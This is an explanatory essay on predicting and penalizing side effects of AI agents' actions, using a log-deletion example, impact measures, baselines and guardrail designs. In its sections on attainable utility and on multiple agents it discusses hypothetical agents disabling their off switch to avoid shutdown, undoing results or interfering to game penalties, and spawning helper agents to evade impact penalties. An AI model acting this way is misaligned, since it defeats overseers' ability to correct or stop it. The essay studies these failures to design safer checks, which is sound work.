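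The choice of training runs also affected the ratio. A SciWorld model trained only on runs by GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o mini, whose actions often differed from those in the training data. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents, not including GPT-4o mini, raised the ratio to 0.81. This is a concern for a safety check because dangerous actions are likely to be unusual. The experiment doesn't measure that problem directly, since the weaker agent's actions were clumsy and not dangerous, but it does show a world model becoming less reliable when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

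A short prediction can still be useful just before an action that can't be reversed. In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.73% to 33.33%. With up to 50, it was only 25.60%, and the researchers suggest that repeated checking led the agent into situations the world model covered less well.

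*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, covers settings closer to the log server, such as command lines, web searches and software tools. In its benchmark, a language model compares 2,170 predictions with what the real environment returned and rates them for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. These ratings are combined into a score out of 100. The best overall score was 58.71, from a model the team had trained for this purpose, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. The best score was 59.18 on command lines and 37.82 on web searches, which depend on constantly changing outside material.

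These scores don't measure how errors build up, because the model receives the real history before each prediction and never has to continue from its own mistakes. A figure that is easier to interpret comes from cases where an agent working on command-line tasks wrote down what it expected to happen next. After training as a world model, the agent was right in 78.3% of these cases, up from 69.9%. If the errors were independent, three such predictions in a row would all be right about 48% of the time.

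A language model can sometimes follow a longer chain correctly. In one case, a command requested a page from a web server on the same machine and passed the result to a program that formats data. The model worked out that a piece of software was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening for requests. The request would fail without a message, and the formatting program would receive no input and stop with a specific error. All six links involve one command on one machine, so they are easier to follow than the effects of a deletion over two months of company business. The team chose this example to show what the model can do, so it doesn't indicate how often the model gets such chains right.

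*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a design meant to keep long simulations consistent. The system stores the current situation in a structured record and instructs the language model to read it before predicting what changes. If the model has to fill in something it has no information about, it must note the uncertainty. In the log server example, the record would still list the logs as deleted on day 60, when a model working from a long conversation might have lost track of the deletion. But the record wouldn't include the auditors if nobody had mentioned them.

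*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* also found that safety predictions become substantially less reliable beyond the near term.

### Counting only foreseeable effects

If no model can follow an action's effects for ever, one answer is to ignore the effects that nobody can foresee. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue for this in *Low-impact agency*, their review of ways to make an AI change the world as little as possible. Lifting a finger slightly disturbs the air, which changes the weather, which may delay the conception of a child by a few seconds. A different child is then born, and history takes a different course. Nobody wants an agent to account for this each time it acts, so Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact should count only predictable effects.

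Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, had earlier argued that the ripples from an action should not count if nobody could use them to predict anything. Naiff and Goel describe a formal version. For every future event in some large set, a forecaster compares two probabilities:

P(event, if the agent acts) and P(event, if the agent does nothing).

If the two are almost equal for every event, the action has a low impact, even if it moves every molecule in the atmosphere.

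One example in a discussion of Armstrong's proposal is an AI in a sealed, insulated box. The electrons moving in its circuits slightly influence the outside world, and this might eventually decide whether there is a hurricane. But learning how the electrons moved wouldn't help anyone forecast the hurricane, so the influence doesn't count.

A toy model shows why. Suppose a hurricane happens exactly when an odd number of small events occur, so changing any one event always causes or prevents a hurricane. A forecaster knows about the electrons in the box and is 90% sure about each of 50 other events. Each uncertain event multiplies the electrons' effect on the forecast by 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so a change in the electrons shifts the forecast probability of a hurricane by 0.80⁵⁰, or about 0.001 percentage points. Real weather involves far more than 50 unknown events.

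Critics in the same discussion replied that some large effects of a small act are foreseeable. Suppose someone asks the AI a mathematical question, and the AI knows that its answer will complete a proof, which will lead to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The answer may be a single word, but its effects would count under Armstrong's rule. The rule excludes random knock-on effects but doesn't settle what to do about large effects that people might want.

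A more troubling objection is that an agent could use ignorance as an excuse. An agent that releases poison into a river may not know who will drink the water, but it can still foresee deaths, and it seems absurd to let it ignore them. If a million people drink the water and the poison kills one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 100, which the agent can calculate before it acts.

This reply works only if the check measures the right quantity. Each person's risk of dying rises by 0.01 percentage points, so a check that examines the million people one at a time and ignores changes below 0.1 points would flag none of them. Predicting the total as well would reveal 100 deaths. Similarly, in the log server case, it may be impossible to predict which payments auditors will ask about, but it is easy to predict that they will ask about some.

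The reply also doesn't help when the agent lacks the relevant facts. An agent that has never heard of the audit gives the same probability of a stalled audit whether or not it deletes the logs. It therefore judges the deletion harmless, and an agent with an even poorer world model would judge even more actions harmless. Armstrong's version tries to avoid this by having the agent estimate what an ideal forecaster would predict, but an agent that doesn't know auditors exist can't estimate this well either. The rule must therefore also require the checker to look for information it could reasonably obtain, for example by asking the finance department who uses the logs.

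### When every action changes everything

Counting too many effects can be just as dangerous as counting too few. Suppose an impact measure takes a million weather readings a year after the agent acts and counts how many differ from those in a world where the agent did nothing. Because the weather is chaotic, even switching on the agent's computer would change practically all of them. A harmless plan would score about one million, and so would a plan that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city, so a penalty based on this score gives the agent no reason to avoid the deliberate harm.

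An administrator could run into the same problem when testing the deletion by running two copies of the server, one with the deletion and one without, and counting the files that differ after 30 days. Small timing differences will have changed the time stamps and the order of entries in most active files, even if nothing important differs. If the agent's plan also corrupted the customer records, the count would hardly rise.

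Under the foreseeable-effects rule, the score leaves out whatever switching on a computer does to next year's hurricanes, because nobody can predict it. The score still includes a hurricane that an agent steers, because the agent can predict where it will go. On the server, the administrator can run each copy several times with slightly different timing and look for differences that appear in every run with the deletion and in none without it. This would distinguish the corrupted customer records from the time stamps.

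This failure might not show up in early tests. A simple world model connects an action with only a few other things, so a count of changes distinguishes plans with large effects from plans with small ones. If the agent later gets a more detailed model that connects every action with everything, all plans reach the maximum score and the count can no longer distinguish them.

However, being foreseeable isn't enough to make an effect worth counting. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. The effect is foreseeable, and measured by the mass it displaces, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Effects like this could dominate a check with a very long horizon unless someone specifies which changes matter to people.

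### Cluelessness

Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about human decisions. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea of the total consequences of what they do. Many everyday acts influence who is born, and those people have children and influence others in turn, for as long as humanity exists, so people can foresee only a tiny part of what follows from their acts. If an act is right only when its total consequences are best, as consequentialists believe, hardly anyone can know which acts are right.

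One reply is that the unknown effects cancel in expectation. Lifting a finger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might keeping it still, and there is no reason to think either more likely. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies giving the two possibilities equal probabilities. In 2016, Hilary Greaves accepted the reply for cases like this one, where every reason for expecting a bad result from one option has an exact counterpart for the other. She called such cases simple cluelessness.

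Greaves used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving a child's life may affect the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no obvious justification for treating the total effect as zero.

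The log deletion involves both kinds. It changes the exact second at which later programs start, which could indirectly help or harm somebody years from now. A checker can safely leave that out, since the same is true if the agent does nothing. But suppose the logs also contain customers' addresses. If a thief breaks into the server next month, the deletion means that the thief will find less, but also that an investigator will have less evidence of what the thief did. Both effects are foreseeable, but the checker may have no good estimate of which is larger. It should report both instead of "no expected effect", because the company's security staff might be able to judge which is larger.

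### Deciding when to stop

A checker has to stop predicting at some point, and the simplest rule is to stop after a fixed time. A 30-day horizon includes the billing failure but not the audit. A 60-day horizon would include the audit too, but only someone who already knew about the audit would have a reason to choose 60 days. Naiff and Goel also note that when an action is compared with doing nothing, the window must be long enough to cover the action's delayed effects.

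Another rule drops any chain of events that becomes too unlikely. Suppose the checker ignores everything with a probability below 5%. It knows that audits happen once a year, so it gives a 25% chance that one falls within the next 90 days. It also gives a 30% chance that the auditors will need these files, and a 50% chance that no other record will do. The probability of a stalled audit is then

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0375,

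and the checker drops it. If a stalled audit costs the company $200,000, the expected loss is $7,500, which is far more than the price of 40 GB of storage. Multiplying probability by cost before applying the cut-off would fix this case. It wouldn't fix a further weakness, which is that the result depends on how finely the checker divides the possibilities. If it considers each of the next 13 weeks separately, the chance of an audit starting in any one week is about 2%. The checker would then drop every one of them, although together they make up 25%.

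A checker can also compare the predictions for each option and stop when they no longer differ. If two predicted situations are the same in every respect that affects the future, all later predictions will be the same too, so the checker loses nothing by stopping. On the log server, an existing rule deletes the logs on day 90, so the folder is empty from then on under both options.

| Stopping rule | Billing failure (day 3) | Stalled audit (day 60) |
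|---|---|---|
| Stop after 30 days | Included | Missed |
| Drop anything below 5% | Included | Missed, at 3.75% |
| Stop when the options no longer differ | Included | Included, if the world model covers audits |

The comparison has to cover the whole situation, not only the harms. Suppose an administrator repairs the billing job on day 5 and sends the missing invoices. On day 10 everything works under both options, and a checker that compares only current problems would stop there. A checker that also compares the files would find that the logs are still missing under one option, and would continue. It might have to run past day 90, when the folder is the same under both options but the company may still be dealing with the failed audit. For a system where differences never disappear, the rule also needs a maximum time.

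Errors in the world model also affect this rule. With an error of 0.02 per step, each prediction can be off by 0.20 after ten steps, so in the worst case two identical options could appear to differ by 0.40. The opposite mistake is probably more common with language models. When asked about the distant future, a model may describe both options in the same general terms, such as "the server continues to run normally". The checker then stops too early because the vague descriptions match.

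The log server deletes old logs after 90 days, and that deletion date is a sensible first horizon for the checker. Whoever set the period presumably thought somebody might need the logs for that long. The checker can read the date on the server and look for anyone who might want the logs before then. This gives it a fair chance of finding the audit without knowing the day the auditors will arrive.

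## Deciding which predicted changes count as side effects

In the 90 days after the agent deletes the logs, customers place orders, programs write thousands of new files, and an existing rule deletes any old logs that remain. A good prediction includes all of these changes, but most have nothing to do with the agent. The checker still has to work out which changes the deletion causes, how much they matter, and which ones the administrator wanted.

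Most of the theory comes from work on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A common approach subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

total score = task reward − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the actual state, meaning the complete situation at one moment, and *s*′ is the state in the baseline. The impact measure *d* gives the size of the difference between them, and *β* sets how heavily that difference counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty can work better than a ban. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so even a small penalty is enough to make it avoid the vase. An agent making an omelette gets no reward unless it breaks some eggs, so it breaks them despite the penalty.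 A ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would stop the agent from making the omelette.

### What to compare the plan with

The simplest baseline is the starting state. By day 91 the company's own rule has deleted the logs, which counts as a change from that baseline even if the agent never touched them. An agent with this baseline could lower its penalty by switching the rule off. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it. With two of the three impact measures they tested, the agent took the dish off the belt, although this brought it no closer to its goal.

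The inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent never acted. The customer still eats the sushi in this baseline, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the benefits of the task now count as differences from the baseline. On the log server, the disk stays full in the baseline, so an agent that has collected its reward for freeing 40 GB could lower its penalty by filling the disk with junk. Undoing one's own results like this is called offsetting.

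Krakovna and colleagues illustrate offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Each run lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase breaks at step 4 if nobody touches it, and the agent loses 2 points for every step at which the vase is broken in one course of events and intact in the other. The agent can take the vase off at step 1 and leave it off, or put it back at step 2, in which case it breaks at step 6.

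| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise, without rollouts | Stepwise, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 50 | 16 | 50 | 16 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back | 20 | 46 | 50 | −14 |

Under the inaction baseline, a rescued vase differs from the broken one at 17 steps, from step 4 to step 20, for a penalty of 34 points. Putting the vase back limits the difference to steps 4 and 5 and reduces the penalty to 4 points. The agent scores best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then destroying the vase.

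The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent did earlier. The agent no longer loses points at every later step for having taken the vase off, so it has no reason to undo that action. But if the checker compares only the states right after each action, it misses delayed effects. Just after step 2, the vase is intact whether or not the agent has put it back. When the vase breaks at step 6, it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step. Both plans score 50, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that saves the vase.

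With inaction rollouts, the checker also counts the delayed effects. After each action, it predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing more, and compares this with what would have happened if the agent had skipped that action too. The two rollouts for step 1 differ at 17 steps, which adds a 34-point penalty. Those for step 2 differ at steps 6 through 20, which adds another 30 points. The best plan is now to leave the vase in a safe place.

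Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can fail to give an agent a reason to prevent damage that its own earlier action would cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the stepwise baseline gives no credit for preventing it. The inaction baseline does, because it assumes the agent stayed at home, in which case the vase survives.

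Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want it because the open door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas rescuing the vase was the purpose of the first task. The 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended a baseline of inaction from the start of the task, with a reward designed so that the AI gains nothing by undoing the task. On the log server, that could mean rewarding the AI for space that is still free at the end of the month instead of for the deletion.

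This works better over days than over years. Naiff and Goel point out that other people make decisions based on what an agent has changed, so reversing an old change can do serious harm. If the company has since reorganised its billing around the empty folder, restoring the old files might break billing a second time.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize it. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the company without a working copy. A better baseline would be "finish the move in the usual way", but someone has to write such a default for each kind of task.

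Chance events also make side effects harder to identify. Suppose a visitor comes into the room on 10% of days and knocks over the vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor on those days or break the vase on other days. Comparing the plan with an average day gets both cases slightly wrong. The checker should instead compare it with a day on which the same chance events occur, which is easy in a simulator but hard elsewhere.

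### When to compare

Suppose the checker compares the server's files with the baseline only on day 120. By then the logs are gone with or without the agent, so the checker finds no difference in the log folder and misses the audit that failed on day 60.

The checker can avoid this by comparing the two courses of events on every day and adding up the differences. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 formula does this with weights that shrink over time, so that the total can't grow without limit:

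value of a rollout = (1 − *γ*) × (*V*₀ + *γV*₁ + *γ*²*V*₂ + …)

*V*ₖ is the value of the predicted state after *k* steps, and *γ* is a discount factor slightly below 1. Let each step be a day, let *γ* be 0.99, and let *V* be 1 on days when the logs exist and 0 otherwise. Without the agent, the logs exist from day 0 to day 89, so the result is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.60. If the agent deletes the logs, the result is 0. The difference is therefore about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas comparing the states on day 120 alone gave a difference of 0.

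### Three ways to score the difference

Instead of counting changed files, three well-known measures ask what an action makes harder to do later.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, starts with how easily an agent can get from one state to another:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*^*N*(*x*; *y*)]

*N*(*x*; *y*) is the number of steps from state *x* to state *y*, and E is the average over chance events. The maximum is over all policies, meaning all the rules the agent could follow in choosing its actions. *R* is 1 if the agent is already in state *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

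*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

*S* is the set of all states, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *y* in *S*. Each term is the larger of the difference and 0, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't make up for one the agent can no longer reach.

Suppose the logs can only be in their folder, in an archive or deleted. Each change takes one step, nobody can recover deleted logs, and *γ* is 0.9.

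| Where the logs are now | *R* to "in folder" | *R* to "in archive" | *R* to "deleted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In folder | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the baseline, the logs are in their folder. The penalty for archiving them is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03, and the penalty for deleting them is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking 100 vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Relative reachability improves on this, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Suppose a room has 100 vases, nothing else in it can change, and the number of steps needed to reach a state is ignored. Breaking one vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, those in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is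 0.5. The penalty for breaking all 100 is almost exactly 1, only twice as much.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the effect on goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and checks how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

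score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent can expect for extra goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and pursues that goal from then on. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the reward for the actual task, and *λ* weights the penalty. Dividing by the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) keeps the result from depending on the scale of the rewards.

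For the log server, suppose the extra goals have these values:

| Extra goal | Do nothing | Delete the logs | Delete a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run billing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Answer auditors | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Store new backups | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 22 | 8 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 16. With a task reward of 1 and *λ* = 0.5, deleting the logs scores 1 − 0.5 × 22/16, or 0.31, and deleting the cache scores 0.75, so the agent deletes the cache. But the whole penalty of 8 for deleting the cache comes from the extra room for backups, which the administrator would presumably like.

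Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals, because penalizing only losses would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If the designers were about to switch the agent off to correct a mistake, disabling the switch would make it better able to achieve nearly every goal.

The off-switch example also shows how much rollouts can change the penalty. Suppose the only extra goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with *γ* = 0.996, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing at that step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next one, so the penalty is only 1. If the checker instead compares rollouts in which the agent does nothing after the first step, it compares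 staying on with being shut down, and the penalty is about 250.

The future-task method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks:

bonus(*s*) = *β* × *D*(*s*) × Σ *F*(*i*) × *V*ᵢ(*s*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is task *i*, which means reaching a particular goal state. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the average of *γ* raised to the number of steps from *s* to that goal. *β* sets the weight of future tasks, and *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* otherwise. In this simple form, the agent has a reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because some future task might need the dish. The full method therefore also counts the steps from the baseline state *s*′ and uses the larger number:

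*V*ᵢ(*s*, *s*′) = E[*γ*^max(*N*ᵢ(*s*), *N*ᵢ(*s*′))]

An agent then earns nothing for keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway.

If the three log states are equally likely to be the goal, and we leave out *β* and *D*, doing nothing earns (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.93, archiving earns 0.90 and deleting earns 0.30. Archiving therefore loses 0.03 and deleting loses 0.63, the same as under relative reachability. The two methods always give the same incentives when nothing happens by chance. The baseline also solves the problem with the 90-day rule. After day 90, the simple form gives 0.93 to an agent that blocked the rule and 0.33 to one that let it run. The full form gives them 0.30 and 0.33 respectively, so the agent does slightly better by leaving the rule alone.

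### What the early experiments found

In 2018, researchers tested all three measures in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline avoided interference and offsetting. They also pushed a box out of their way without getting it stuck in a corner. Agents using the older measure pushed the box into the corner with every baseline.

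Turner and colleagues used five tests, covering a box, a person in the way, an off-switch, the vase on the belt, and a moving pallet that the agent should leave alone. A version of attainable utility preservation with a perfect model of the gridworld passed all five. Changing the baseline to inaction made it fail the vase test, and penalizing only losses made it fail the off-switch test. A version that learned without rollouts also failed the off-switch test. In the box test, five randomly generated extra goals were enough to prevent the side effect, although none of them involved the box.

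In 2020, an exact version of the future-task method with a baseline caused no side effects or interference in any gridworld it could handle. It ran out of memory on the largest one, a puzzle with three boxes. A version that estimated the bonus with a neural network could handle the puzzle but still caused 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without any bonus.

These results were encouraging, but the problems were very small. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers chose *β* by checking each value against a score of what the designers actually wanted, and nobody has such a score for a real server. Exact relative reachability also needs a value for every pair of states. If just 100 files on the log server can each be present or absent, there are about 10³⁰ states.

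### How researchers now test language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents keep the idea of a comparison but mostly replace the formulas with lists. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, defines unauthorized changes as

changes the agent made − (changes the user authorized + routine bookkeeping).

*Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether outsiders can see an unauthorized change. Its results show that side effects are especially worth looking for when the item to be changed belongs to a series or thread. Agents made unauthorized changes in 22.1% of those runs, and in 9.4% of runs where the item stood largely alone.

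The harm tests in VeriHarm-Bench, from Chen and colleagues, are quick and repeatable, but each detects only the harm its designer had in mind.

Comparing the whole state can catch damage that nobody listed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 cases of damage on its main task. In 18 of them, the agents left the record's status alone but altered something else, such as its description or closing notes. The task's success check covered only the fields named in the goal, so all 18 runs passed.

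*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a test that compares a database before and after each run, including its permissions and data retention settings. The main score counts planted records that the agent lost or altered beyond what the task called for, and that are still missing after an attempt to recover them. Before running the test, the researchers deliberately damaged the databases to make sure the comparison would detect the damage. The comparison uses the starting-state baseline, which is reasonable in a test environment where little else happens. On a live database, it would also detect every order that customers placed during the run.

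None of these four benchmarks computes relative reachability or attainable utility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does keep the attainable utility penalty, but replaces its *Q* values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. A language-model agent therefore doesn't need to work out how well it could pursue every extra goal.

### Effects that come from success

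A list of authorized changes doesn't specify how to treat the results of those changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. Once the cars are pink, their owners will notice and wonder what happened. If the AI is penalized for this effect, it has an incentive to stop people from seeing their cars. Similarly, an AI penalized for lowering the death rate by curing cancer could cancel out that change by killing people.

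Exempting everything that follows from the task's success could also exempt serious harm. Suppose the AI paints the cars pink using paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. The task has succeeded, but the machines go on copying themselves until they have consumed everything nearby. The exemption covers this as well as the owners' surprise. Exempting only harmless results would require specifying what people consider harmful, which a simple measure of impact was meant to avoid.

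Similarly, with 40 GB free on the log server, programs can keep writing to disk, as the administrator intended. But a backup program that had paused for lack of space could also restart and overwrite the only good copy of last month's data. Both results follow from the free space, so a rule that exempts one also exempts the other.

The same question comes up in ordinary office work. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the agent has to move a meeting that includes people from other companies. The benchmark counts sending them the new time as unauthorized. Some users would agree, but others would be annoyed if those people came at the old time. The researchers treat their list of permissions as a default that others can inspect and change, which seems fair because the request doesn't settle whether the agent may notify people outside the company.

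#### Counting only unusual effects

Another rule penalizes an effect only if it is unusual among the ways of doing the task. Nearly every way of painting cars pink leads their owners to notice, but very few involve paint that copies itself. On the log server, the agent might free 40 GB by deleting a cache, compressing old files, moving data to another disk, uninstalling unused programs or deleting the logs. All of these give programs more room to write, so the rule doesn't penalize that effect, but it does penalize the loss of payment records because only deleting the logs causes it.

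The answer depends on how one counts the possible plans. If the agent lists six different commands for deleting the logs alongside the four other methods, the logs are lost in six of the ten plans, and losing them becomes the usual result even though nothing about the server has changed. Someone would have to decide which plans are really the same, and an agent that writes its own list of options could influence the outcome.

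The rule also exempts any harm that most methods share. Suppose most ways of shutting down a damaged nuclear plant release some radioactivity. The AI should release as little as possible, but the rule doesn't penalize the usual amount. If the rule penalizes any departure from that amount, the AI has a reason not to release less. Penalizing only larger releases would fix this, but we know to do that only because we already know that radioactivity is bad.

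#### Exempting chosen causal routes

A designer can also specify which chains of cause and effect to leave out. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the mathematics for a related purpose. They wanted agents that don't use certain parts of the world as a means to an end. These are parts, such as people's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write down a good reward and where deliberate influence can easily do harm. Their method evaluates an action as if it had no effect on such a part:

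score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be under the default action)

*U* is the total reward, *a* is the action, and *Z* is the protected part of the world.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10 points. With the person's position as *Z*, the calculation assumes that the person is still on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

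An impact measure could use the same calculation to exempt some results. For the cars, the checker would predict the effects of painting them as if their owners still saw the old colour. The prediction would then leave out the owners' surprise but still include the multiplying machines. For the log server, the checker would hold the amount of free space at its old value. The prediction would then leave out the fact that programs can now write to disk, but it would still include the billing failure, because that comes from the missing logs rather than the free space.

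Unfortunately, the overwritten backup disappears too. It comes from the free space, just like the results the administrator wanted. To keep it in the prediction, the designer would have to treat the backup program as a separate route, and would do so only after thinking of that harm. Exempting routes is still an improvement on exempting everything that follows from success, because the designer can leave out one route at a time. It doesn't avoid the judgement about which results are acceptable. (The overseer could also leave that judgement to people, or learn from their past answers which changes they object to.)

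The method also has technical limits. When an effect takes more than one step, experiments alone generally can't show how much of it travels along each route, so the checker needs a causal model or further assumptions. In its original use, the method removes only the incentive to change the protected part. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with simulated users who became more interested in whatever a recommendation system showed them. When the system had nothing to gain from changing the users' tastes, their tastes still drifted, but more slowly. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

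### When another agent would have done it anyway

Stuart Armstrong, whose rule about foreseeable effects raised similar difficulties, also noticed a problem with two agents. Both have the same task and normally share the work, but if one does nothing, the other does everything. Suppose each deletes half of the logs in a folder. The first agent compares this with doing nothing, predicts that the second would then delete the whole folder, and concludes that its action makes no difference. The second agent reasons the same way, so each counts its impact as zero even though together they delete all the logs.

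A better comparison assumes that neither agent acts. That works if the checker knows about both agents, which it may not if they belong to different departments. Choosing a baseline is harder when the replacement is a person. If the agent doesn't free the space, the administrator may well delete the logs by hand. The baseline should still leave the logs in place, no matter who might have deleted them, because the company runs the check to keep its audit from failing, and a warning would be just as useful to the administrator. This holds even if the agent arguably isn't responsible for the stalled audit.

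During one task, an agent could also set up a second agent to take over if it stops. Together they do just what the first would have done alone, so adding the second seems to change nothing. In the next task, each can count on the other to take over, so each scores zero for side effects. The checker could consider several tasks together, but the agent might then gain by influencing which tasks people give it later.

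Naiff and Goel discuss a related loophole in measures that count only the agent's own abilities. An agent penalized for gaining abilities can create a second agent and let it gain them instead, as long as the first agent doesn't control the second once the second starts to act. Creating a second agent doesn't get around a penalty for losing abilities, so the loophole doesn't affect relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, as it must to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, and a second agent can get around that part of the penalty.

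## What to do with a predicted harm, and whether it makes agents safer

The check on the log server has predicted a billing failure on day 3 and a stalled audit on day 60, and has counted both as side effects. The agent's delete command is still pending. The company can pass the warning on as advice, block the command until the agent proposes something better, make the agent rewrite its plan, ask a human, or let the agent proceed in reversible stages.

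### Advice, blocking and replanning

If the warning is only advice, the agent decides whether to follow it. This suits a predictor that raises many false alarms, because the agent may have information the predictor lacks. For example, if the agent has already moved the billing job's input to another folder, it can ignore the warning and free the space. But the agent may also ignore a correct warning.

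A block takes that decision away from the agent. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns a short reason with each block, and the agent then proposes a different action. The state of the machine has not changed, so a mistaken block does little more than delay the task. On the log server, an agent told that "the billing job reads this folder" could delete a cache instead.

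A cruder guardrail ends the whole run at the first warning, which protects the logs but leaves the disk full. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks with guardrails of this kind. Its own system, which gives the agent feedback, improved both safety and task completion.

The feedback can leave more or less of the judgement to the agent. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guardrail's feedback doesn't specify how serious the problem is, so the agent has to work that out. If the agent thinks a different tool or different settings would solve the problem, it proposes a new action for the guardrail to check. This leaves an important decision to the model that proposed the harmful action.

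A blocked agent may also keep proposing slight variations of the same deletion, so its retries need a limit. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a human the full history.

Sometimes the whole plan is flawed. Suppose the agent plans to delete the oldest files until 40 GB is free. If the guardrail stops it from deleting the log folder, the agent will move on to the next oldest files, which might be last year's backups. A better plan would start by finding files that no program or person needs.

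SafePred has the agent revise both its step and its plan, and Chen and colleagues tested it without each part. With both parts, the agent complied in all 44 long-term tasks and completed 11. Without replanning, it complied in 41 and completed 9. Without feedback on individual steps, it complied in all 44 but completed only 7. Chen and colleagues emphasize replanning, but differences of two to four tasks are too small to establish which part matters more.

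Asking a human is the best response when only a person has the missing information. The administrator can call the finance department and learn about the audit, which isn't recorded in any file on the server. Human attention is limited, though, so the company can't do this for every command.

### Proceeding in stages that can be undone

A plan is abortable if people can stop it partway and be left with little lasting change. At any point, the steps taken so far and the steps needed to abort should together have a small impact. Being able to switch off the agent isn't enough, because in the example of the cars painted with self-copying machines, that doesn't stop the machines the AI has already made. To make that plan abortable, the AI would have to build a shutdown mechanism into every machine from the start.

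An abortable plan for the log server could look like this:

1. Rename the log folder just before the billing job's next run. If the job fails, restore the name and run the job again.
2. If the job succeeds, move the logs to cheaper storage, which frees the 40 GB.
3. Delete the logs on day 90, when the existing rule would have deleted them anyway.

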